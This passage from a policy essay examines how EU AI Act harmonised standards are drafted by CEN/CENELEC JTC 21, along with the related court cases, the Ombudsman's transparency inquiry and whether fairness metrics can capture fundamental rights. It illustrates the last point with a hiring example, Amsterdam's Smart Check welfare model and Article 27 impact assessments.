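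Both points seem to apply to AI standards, since a committee that decides how far to trade accuracy against fairness is using discretion, and JTC 21 does not publish its minutes. But whether the Commission delegates anything to CEN and CENELEC is disputed. On one view it does not, because it receives only a draft and keeps the decision itself. Providers may ignore a harmonised standard, the standards bodies may refuse the Commission's request to write one, and the standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it.

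The Court of Justice has never applied Meroni to harmonised standards. It relaxed the doctrine in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency keep a power to ban short selling because the legislation defined that power closely and courts could review its use. But that agency is a public body, and for a private one, much depends on how thoroughly the Commission checks a standard before citing it, because a superficial check in effect leaves the decision to the standards committee.

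### James Elliott: a cited standard is EU law

The leading case on the status of standards is also about building materials. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The contractor sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the latter could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock, since a private body had written it.

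In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), the court held in October 2016 that it could interpret a harmonised standard. Once cited in the Official Journal, such a standard forms part of EU law, because following it brings the presumption of conformity. The court relied on the fact that the Commission requests the standard, must subject the work to "detailed monitoring" and must confirm that the final draft complies before publishing the reference. The contract dispute itself remained a matter for Irish law.

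A national court that is unsure what EN 18286 requires can therefore now ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. Challenging a standard for falling short of the AI Act is harder, because CEN and CENELEC are private associations and EU courts review the acts of EU institutions. The challenger would have to contest the Commission's decision to cite the standard. A rejected job applicant who learned that software was involved in the decision could in principle make that challenge in a national lawsuit and persuade the judge to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

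The Commission tightened its procedures after the ruling. It wrote a new template for standardisation requests and guidance for the officials who check finished standards, and it moved citations of standards from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. In *Harmonised standards* (2018), a communication on transparency and legal certainty, the Commission also stressed that standards remove technical barriers to trade. That was the system's original justification, but it offers little guidance on who should make decisions about rights.

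### Public.Resource.Org: people may read the law

If a standard is law, people should be able to read it. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the texts.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to give access to harmonised standards in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the rule of law requires free access to EU law. People protected by a law must be able to check whether those bound by it comply. The court did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted.

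The judgment entitles a job applicant or a trade union to ask for EN 18286, but it doesn't make access immediate. The European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025) is a reply to a lawyer who, acting for several clients, had first requested standards on 31 May 2024. In mid-November the lawyer had to ask the Commission to review its position.

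In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only on citation, so the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. This is a reasonable reading, since the judgment depends on legal effects. But the Commission also said that there could be no overriding public interest in disclosing the preparatory documents. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a later letter in the same inquiry, points out that the court had not taken a position on that.

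A reader of the finished standard can see which rule the committee chose, but not which alternatives it rejected or who argued against them. By the time the text becomes public as law, it is too late to influence it.

### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates business lobbying, published a count of JTC 21 members in early 2025. According to a summary, *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, 55% of the 143 people in the sample represented companies or consultancies, 23 (16%) represented academia and 13 (9%) represented civil society. The group must have traced the affiliations itself, because the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

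On 14 March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. It gave no breakdown, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

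Both figures can be right. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, about 79 people came from companies or consultancies and 64 did not. If all 64 belonged to the four groups in the Commission's statement, just eight consultants describing themselves as "independents" would bring the total to 72 out of 143, slightly over half. A self-employed consultant who advises AI companies could plausibly be counted as either a consultant or an independent.

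The two counts also date from different months, and a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to classify consultants, and publishing their affiliations and clients could settle it.

Neither figure measures influence. An expert with two days a week for the work can draft clauses, while one with two days a month can comment on them. The chair of a working group also has more influence than an ordinary member. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and receives EU funding, leads the group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

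ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in every working group. ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the inclusiveness task group and takes part in several others. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The children's rights organisation 5Rights, the network of equality bodies Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit are also active. In January 2025 the Commission called the number of civil society experts exceptionally high for a standards committee, which seems plausible given this list.

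The Commission also defends industry's participation, arguing that companies have the expertise to turn legal requirements into technical specifications and are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a good reason to include them, but a weaker reason to let them participate anonymously, since readers of a clause on acceptable risk have an interest in knowing whether its author sells the product.

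### What it costs to take part

JTC 21 has been working since June 2021, and experts' employers generally pay for their time. Unlike a charity, a company that plans to sell recruitment software gets a commercial return on this expense, because it learns early what the standard will require and may be able to steer the text toward methods it already uses.

The EU compensates for this with grants. On average, it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and Small Business Standards €1.65 million for specific activities. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers all standards work, from machines to building materials. ETUC's share would pay for only a handful of specialists to cover every industry.

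The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the regulation on standards found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process, the rules of the standards bodies and a shortage of people who understand standardisation. Scattered participation at national level is also a serious handicap, because the national members cast the votes.

According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC have postponed all new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the working groups have dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The pause is meant to speed up the AI standards by concentrating scarce experts on the urgent drafts, but a consumer group proposing a standard the Commission did not request has to wait.

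### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory sent its questions to the European Commission in December 2024. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the Commission called transparency a key principle for standards organisations but said that personal data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes widely. It also said it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produced or for how they produced it.

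In May 2025 the group sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that rule-of-law principles applied to the drafting. On the same day it requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for risk management. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before receiving an answer. On 28 August the department in charge of AI replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations.

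That answer depends on what counts as holding a document. EU rules on access cover documents in an institution's possession, and the documents at issue stayed on the standards bodies' platform. Yet the Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials from one of its AI Office units could open the committee's folders there. The group could have asked for a review to contest the point but did not.

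The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September 2025 with thirteen questions. She wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. She also asked to inspect the interim reviews of the draft standards and a list of the committee's members and their affiliations.

In a more careful reply in February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work in detail and assessing the finished standards, but maintained that it could not interfere with their technical content. It also explained that CEN and CENELEC working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Under the code of conduct, participants who use unminuted information from a meeting need consent to reveal who attended or whom the attendees work for.

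CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers, and noted that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. People can follow progress through these channels and make real criticisms during the enquiry, as the 1,288 comments on EN 18286 showed. But outsiders who comment at that stage see a nearly complete text and don't know who wrote it.

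Anjinho was satisfied with the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to include more people, but not with transparency. On 30 April 2026 she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the official summary of her decision, gives three reasons. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it is working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and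 suggested ways to do so.

Both sides can cite this decision. The Commission can say that an independent watchdog examined its supervision and found no fault. But the Ombudsman judges only whether EU institutions administer properly. She has no mandate over CEN and CENELEC, and she could not decide whether legislators should have given this task to private bodies. Her suggestions are also not binding.

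### Proposals for reform

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those governing the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and balance the interests represented. The transparency rules for expert groups, as published by the European Ombudsman, require agendas and minutes to be available through a public register. Minutes should be detailed enough to show what positions participants took.

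The Commission rejected the comparison. It said that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that such a rule would exclude the companies that develop AI systems. This is a sound argument against adopting all the expert-group rules, but publishing a list of employers would exclude nobody. The Commission's 2016 rules on expert groups also allow companies to sit as openly declared representatives of their own interests, while requiring independence of people appointed in a personal capacity.

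The financial argument against disclosure is stronger. National standards bodies fund part of their work by selling standards, and the Commission said that anyone proposing disclosure would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing every working draft might give away much of what they sell. Publishing experts' names and affiliations would not, although it might deter some who prefer to speak freely.

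The Commission also called the standards bodies' organisation an internal matter for private associations, but legislators have intervened in it before. In 2022, they amended Regulation 1025/2012, the law on European standardisation, because of worries about the influence of foreign companies, especially in ETSI. Only representatives of national standards bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area may now take certain decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. If legislators can restrict voting in this way, they can presumably also require a list of the people who draft the standards.

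BEUC, the consumer organisation, has called for a standardisation governance act. A separate law could deal directly with how the standards bodies are run, whereas a revision of Regulation 1025/2012 has to serve many other purposes. The revision that the Commission proposed in October 2026 aims to make standards quicker to produce. Publishing drafts earlier could slow the work, because somebody would have to answer the extra comments, but those comments might also expose faults while they are still easy to correct.

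The smallest step, a public list of affiliations, may not need a new law. The Commission's request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and civil society to take part. If the Commission extends or replaces that request when it expires in February 2027, it could ask for the list as well. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but the Commission gives them grants and decides whether to cite their work.

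## Can a technical standard measure respect for a fundamental right?

Even if JTC 21 published all its minutes and every expert's employer, critics would still object that no committee can turn respect for a right into something a provider measures before sale. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took the opposite view in 2020. De Cooman's lecture on standardising fairness, *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)* (2025), quotes her as saying that AI which might interfere with people's rights must be tested and certified before sale, as cars, cosmetics and toys are. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a test can establish about a right.

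### Two ways of reasoning about harm

A safety engineer identifies a possible harm, estimates its likelihood and severity, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and devises a test of whether the product stays below that level. For the toy truck, the harm is choking and the test is the cylinder. Everyone accepts that some risk remains. The AI Act uses the same definition of risk for fundamental rights.

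Lawyers approach an interference with a right differently. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter permits one only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does a law provide for the interference?
2. Does it leave the essence of the right intact?
3. Does it serve an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others?
4. Is it necessary, so that no milder measure would achieve the aim?
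5. Is it proportionate, so that the benefit justifies the intrusion?

An engineer testing the stadium's face-identification software would measure how often it raises a false alarm. A judge would ask which law allows the club to scan 50,000 faces to find a dozen banned supporters, and whether stewards could check names on tickets instead. If they could, the scanning is unnecessary, even if the software never makes a mistake. The judge might decide differently if the police used the same software for one evening to find a kidnapped child.

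In *It's complicated*, a paper that explains discrimination law to computer scientists, Meding (2025) writes that fundamental rights cannot be ranked or quantified in general and have to be applied case by case. He adds that the Charter mainly binds public bodies, and that lawyers dispute how far it binds private companies. For private employers, the right to equal treatment applies mainly through the EU's equality directives, which have their own test for when unequal treatment is justified.

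### A thousand job applicants

An invented example shows what happens when a number is used in place of that test. The recruitment software receives 600 applicants from group A, of whom 150 are qualified, and 400 from group B, of whom 60 are qualified. It makes no mistakes, so it selects exactly those 210 people. That is 25% of group A and 15% of group B, so group B's selection rate is 0.6 times group A's.

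Under a rule of thumb in US practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so the error-free tool fails. To reach 0.8 without changing its choices in group A, it would have to select 80 people from group B (20%), 20 of them unqualified. It could instead select only 112 people from group A and turn away 38 who are qualified. Either change makes the tool less accurate. Selecting the 20 unqualified people also creates a new inequality, because an unqualified applicant would have a 6% chance of selection in group B (20 out of 340) and none in group A.

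Even in the United States, the ratio only starts an inquiry. Federal guidelines from 1978 set out the 0.8 rule, but an employer that falls below it can defend its method by showing that it relates to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes that the question under the Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The rule may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

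EU law sets no numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. Under the equality directives, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Judges do look at statistics, however. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court did not find this gap considerable at first sight, but added that a smaller one might be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years.

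A ratio of 0.6 would probably be enough to make the employer justify its criterion. If the job is driving lorries and "qualified" means holding a lorry licence, the employer can do this easily. If "qualified" means having worked for ten years without a break, and group B consists of women, the employer would have to show that the job requires an unbroken career. The tool is error-free and selects the same numbers of people in both cases, but the first employer is probably acting lawfully and the second probably isn't.

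A provider that aimed for 0.8 could even break the law by reaching it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified rival. Software that added 20 unqualified women because of their sex would go much further than that rule.

Accuracy does not guarantee respect for a fundamental right either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down a clause that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics supported the difference.

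The example also assumes that 60 people in group B are qualified. The software may have learned who is qualified from managers' ratings of earlier recruits. Suppose those managers underrated people from group B, and 90 of the 400 could actually do the job. The "error-free" tool then rejects 30 capable people, yet it scores 100% on any test that compares its choices with the managers' ratings. Had the ratings been fair, the tool would have selected 22.5% of group B, and the ratio would have been 0.9.

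In that case, adding 20 people from group B could correct an injustice, if the tool picked them from among the 30. Whether the adjustment is a distortion or a remedy depends on a fact missing from the data.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into these problems in practice with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Flagged applications were not automatically refused, but investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. Under the AI Act, such a system would most likely be high-risk, because public authorities would use it to help judge who is entitled to benefits, and the provider would carry out the conformity assessment itself.

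The city took almost every precaution that experts recommend. It used a type of model whose workings staff can inspect and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a journalistic reconstruction, the city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, also lists data protection and human rights impact assessments, training to keep staff from trusting the model too much, and several human checks before any decision.

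The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, nevertheless asked the city to stop in March 2022. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered some of the planned variables, such as year of birth, discriminatory, and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications. The city dropped those variables and continued. That dealt with the complaint about discrimination, but the complaint about proportionality was about whether the system should exist, which no bias test could settle.

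The bias tests produced contradictory results. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own data. Their article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the methodology. The table shows four ways of comparing how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| What the measure compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
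|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was thoughtful, but political. Someone who wanted a flag to mean the same for everybody would have chosen the fourth row and concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch people.

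No adjustment could have satisfied everyone, for a mathematical reason that the hiring example can illustrate. Suppose the recruitment software now finds only 70% of the qualified people in each group, and only 70% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. It therefore selects 150 people from group A, of whom 45 are unqualified, and 60 from group B, of whom 18 are unqualified. Those 45 are 10% of the unqualified people in group A, but the 18 are only 5.3% of the unqualified people in group B. When groups contain different proportions of qualified people, an imperfect tool cannot make all three percentages equal across the groups.

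Amsterdam corrected its model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Where investigators had found a problem, the city gave less weight to cases with non-Western applicants and more to cases with Western ones. For applicants with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. Before the correction, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and afterwards the shares were nearly equal. On the measure in the table's fourth row, however, the gap grew, and full-time parents, who had already fared worse than other applicants, fell further behind.

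In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old procedure had, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly better at finding the people who warranted investigation.

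In the city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance but closer on bias, since part of a 22% difference could be chance in a sample of this size. Lighthouse Reports also relied on totals that the city had calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. In any case, good results on past applications did not carry over reliably to new ones. If the high-risk rules had applied, the city could have completed internal control in good faith after the correction, before it had live results that contradicted the file.

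In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision also had a downside for applicants. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and the city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that going back to a biased human process was also a decision. The city had measured the caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the model with.

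### What the critics argue

Much of the scholarly criticism of the AI Act concerns this gap between measurement and judgement. In *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung object in principle to using product-safety techniques to protect rights. Engineers have decades of shared methods for measuring physical danger, but nothing comparable exists for rights. Smuha and Yeung also argue that the Act tests whether a provider has reduced a risk far enough instead of whether an interference with a right is justified.

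Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit call the Act a medley of product safety and fundamental rights, and doubt that the two fit together. Product law sets requirements in advance for a whole class of goods, whereas proportionality, as Meding explains, citing their work, is used to assess an interference with a right. The Smart Check dispute supports their doubt, because the Participation Council objected to the system's purpose and the city responded by changing its design.

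Other critics focus on who defines the Act's vague terms. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. Gornet and Maxwell report that the pair also doubted that the standards bodies had the expertise to assess fundamental rights. Recruiting more rights experts could reduce this problem, but those experts would still have no agreed answer to write into a standard.

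Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt call the questions without agreed answers "hard normative questions". These questions involve a trade-off between competing interests or a choice between interpretations of a contested idea. *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* (Goodman, 2023) gives an example from medical AI. Everyone agrees that a diagnostic tool should work for all patients. To find out whether it does, developers need data about patients' ethnic origin and health, which intrudes on their privacy. An experiment can measure the intrusion and the benefit of a more representative dataset, but it can't determine how much intrusion that benefit justifies. Goodman expects standards bodies to avoid such questions, and suggests that regulators develop working conventions with companies in sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under official supervision.

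Gornet and Maxwell set the strictest limit on standards, arguing that nobody can use them to certify compliance with fundamental rights because violations depend too much on context and only a court can establish them. In their view, a fairness threshold would amount to an officially tolerated level of discrimination, and a company that met it could call its product fair enough and stop improving it. They would let a standard define measures of fairness, but not specify which measure is right for a particular use, set a pass mark, or determine how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

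Summarising test results can hide a value judgement. Some measures of fairness in face recognition compare the best-served group with the worst-served one, and these can change a lot after a small change in the test. Others average across groups and are more stable, but software that fails badly for one group and works very well for the rest can get the same score as software that works adequately for everyone.

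In practice, the drafters seem to have avoided such choices. For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed experts from JTC 21 and concluded that the standards bodies were "playing it safe" by keeping the texts general. She argues that the standards therefore risk repeating ethical principles that the Act was supposed to make precise. The drafts have changed since she last updated the thesis in March 2025, but the risk management draft described earlier still lets the provider decide when a remaining gap is acceptable.

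The drafters must therefore either write a number into a standard, and so decide for every employer and city in Europe how much inequality is tolerable, or leave each provider to decide for itself.

### What standards can do

Defenders of standardisation reply that a standard can settle procedure and disclosure and leave the judgement to the law. Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor who volunteers on the French standards committee for AI, argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that infringements of rights are among the main risks of high-risk AI, so standards for reducing risk have to take them into account. In her view, this does not mean that legislators give up defending those rights, because standards support the law and can teach engineers what it requires.

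A technical standard could prevent some mistakes without relying on a theory of justice. Goodman recounts that researchers trained tools to recognise Covid-19 in adults but took their examples of healthy patients from children, so the tools learned to recognise children instead. A standard that required developers to record whom their data describe, and to check that the two sets of patients were comparable, would probably have caught the mistake.

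Several of the critics accept this role for standards. Gornet and Maxwell want standards to provide a common vocabulary and common measures. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would ensure that users, regulators and judges receive the information they need to decide for themselves.

Article 13 of the Act already requires a provider's instructions to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups, and the provider of recruitment software must enter those instructions in the public EU database. If a standard fixed how to calculate and present the figures, a trade union could compare two recruitment tools. The standard could also require providers to report every measure in the Smart Check table, which would prevent what Meding calls "fairness hacking", where a company picks whichever measure makes its product look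 fair.

However, such a standard would still carry the presumption of conformity once the Commission cited it. A provider could follow every step, publish a ratio of 0.6, give a weak reason for accepting it, and still be presumed to conform. The damage is limited because the presumption covers only the AI Act's requirements and does not shield an employer from a discrimination claim. Under the equality directives, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, even if the software carries a CE mark.

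Another reply is that rights law already uses risk assessment, which weakens the claim that the two are wholly incompatible. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. But that assessment concerns a particular use and must also cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. An organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. Internal control under the AI Act has no equivalent consultation. The Act's closest counterpart to the data protection assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which certain deployers carry out separately.

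The most practical defence is that a measurable minimum is better than none. Courts do use error rates. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about automated checks on air passengers' data, the Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the system were found on review to be false matches. It treated this as a reason to insist that officials examine each match individually, rather than as a pass-or-fail test. Amsterdam's experience also supports measurement. According to the Pulitzer Center, a member of the Participation Council said the group had always called the old process discriminatory. The city's calculation then showed which applicants the caseworkers were more likely to flag wrongly.

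The danger of setting a minimum ratio is that companies will aim only to meet it. This may have happened in New York, where nearly all the published audits cleared 0.8. A ratio is more useful for triggering further scrutiny than for establishing compliance. In the hiring example, a ratio of 0.6 would require the provider to explain what "qualified" means and where its labels came from, but a ratio of 0.9 would not count as a pass.

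Critics also overstate the contrast with safety engineering. Choosing the size of the toy cylinder was a value judgement too, since a larger one would have protected more children and banned more toys. But parents, toymakers and judges all agree that a choking child has been harmed, whereas in the Smart Check case people disagreed about which figure showed the harm.

Three of the critics' objections still hold after these replies. One is that no single number for fairness would be right in every use. Gornet suggests standards for specific uses, with requirements that fit the technology and the context. This would help, because a standard for recruiting lorry drivers could define a relevant qualification far better than one for all high-risk AI. But the uses would have to be very narrow, since the lorry licence and unbroken career examples led to opposite results even though both concern recruitment.

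Tests on a finished product also cannot find every injustice in the labels it learned from, or every combination of characteristics for which it fails. Five yes-or-no characteristics, such as sex, migration background and parenthood, produce 32 combinations. Amsterdam's 1,600 pilot applications would have averaged 50 people per combination, only a few of whom would have been wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights expert who advised the city, warned that the corrected model might still discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

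The objection with the most direct consequences for conformity assessment is about who makes the judgement. The 2008 template for EU product law assumes that the manufacturer is "best placed" to assess a product because it knows the design in detail. De Cooman doubts that this holds for fundamental rights. The provider of recruitment software knows its model, but not each employer's vacancies, what milder methods the employer could have used, or who will apply. Leaving the judgement to the law therefore means leaving it first to the company that sells the software. A judge will consider the matter only if a rejected applicant finds out enough to sue.

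## What protects rights outside conformity assessment?

Defenders of the AI Act reply that the CE mark never had to protect rights alone. Other rules ban certain uses, place duties on organisations that use AI systems, and give people ways to object. The table shows who acts under each rule and what the rule offers the people affected.

| Rule | Who acts | When | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
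| Bans (Article 5) | Authorities and courts | At any time | Complain, or go to a national court |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Read a summary, if the deployer is a public authority |
| Access to documents (Article 77) | Public bodies that protect rights | When their work requires it | Take the case to such a body |
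| Complaints (Article 85) | Anyone | After suspecting a breach | Complain to a market surveillance authority |
| Explanations (Article 86) | The affected person | After an adverse decision | Demand an explanation from the deployer |
| Data-protection law | The organisation, data protection authorities, courts | Before and during the use of personal data | Ask for the data, object, complain, sue |
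| Equality law | Victims, equality bodies, courts | After unequal treatment | Sue, or ask an equality body for help |

### Banned uses

Under the EU AI Act, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, however accurate the software is. Legislators have already decided that the benefit of such uses can't justify the intrusion, so the Act's bans apply without any measurement. They bind deployers as well as providers, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, people can also rely on the bans directly in a national court and ask for an injunction.

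Most of the bans are narrow, however. Social scoring, for example, is illegal only if the score leads to harmful treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in a context unrelated to the one in which the data was collected.

The newest ban, on child sexual abuse material and on sexual images of people who have not consented, relies partly on product-safety reasoning. A provider violates it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are not "reasonable and adequate". In a recital, the European Union's legislators call safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Somebody therefore has to judge whether an image generator's filters are good enough. But these systems are not normally high-risk, so they undergo no conformity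 assessment, and the question will usually arise only after someone has found the images.

### The deployer's impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers of Annex III systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use one, because deployers know the setting better than the provider. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists who must do so: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

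The assessment must cover six points:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- which specific harms those groups face
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain

None of these points requires the deployer to consider whether it needs the system at all. Amsterdam could have covered all six for Smart Check without answering the Participation Council's objection that the system was disproportionate. A data protection impact assessment must address that question, so the link between the two assessments matters.

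The Omnibus loosened this link. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. This saves work and could bring the question of necessity into the rights assessment. But a bank could fill most of the form with references to data protection and overlook other rights.

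The AI Office must provide a questionnaire template, which under the Omnibus has to allow such cross-references. The template is still a draft. The European Commission invited comments on it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and the consultation runs until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

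After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority by sending it the completed template. The Act does not require the deployer to wait for a reply or the authority to approve the assessment. Data-protection law is stricter. When an organisation consults the data-protection authority about a high risk it can't reduce, that authority normally has eight weeks to respond and can prohibit the processing.

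Public authorities, but not banks and insurers, must also enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

The penalty a deployer faces for skipping the Article 27 assessment depends on national law. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching certain duties, including deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not their duty under Article 27. Each member state also decides whether to fine public authorities.

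### How well organisations assess rights

The official form is not final, so the evidence comes from what organisations did without it. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some had tested for bias, but the tests did not always lead to new measures. One employer measured bias by sex and age, which only raised awareness.

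The interviewees also overlooked rights central to their own fields. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, although several accepted that their software could misjudge a child's reading ability. One deployer said parents received a letter calling the software's analysis "completely objective". Two deployers in the asylum system used AI to search for information about applicants' home countries without telling the applicants, who therefore couldn't challenge the use of AI on appeal.

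The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the duty applied, while many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The interviews show where organisations started but can't be used to predict how Article 27 will work. Some interviewees asked for the kind of template that the AI Office is now preparing. But awareness of discrimination alone may not be enough to improve assessments. FRA found that interviewees knew more about discrimination than those in its 2020 study, yet this did not necessarily lead to better assessments.

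Part of the difficulty is that organisations have little experience to build on. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, point out that existing methods, such as environmental or equality impact assessments, each cover one right or a group of related rights. Article 27 presumably covers every right that a system could affect. Before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations had already worked with its principles under an older directive, but they had no such preparation for most other rights.

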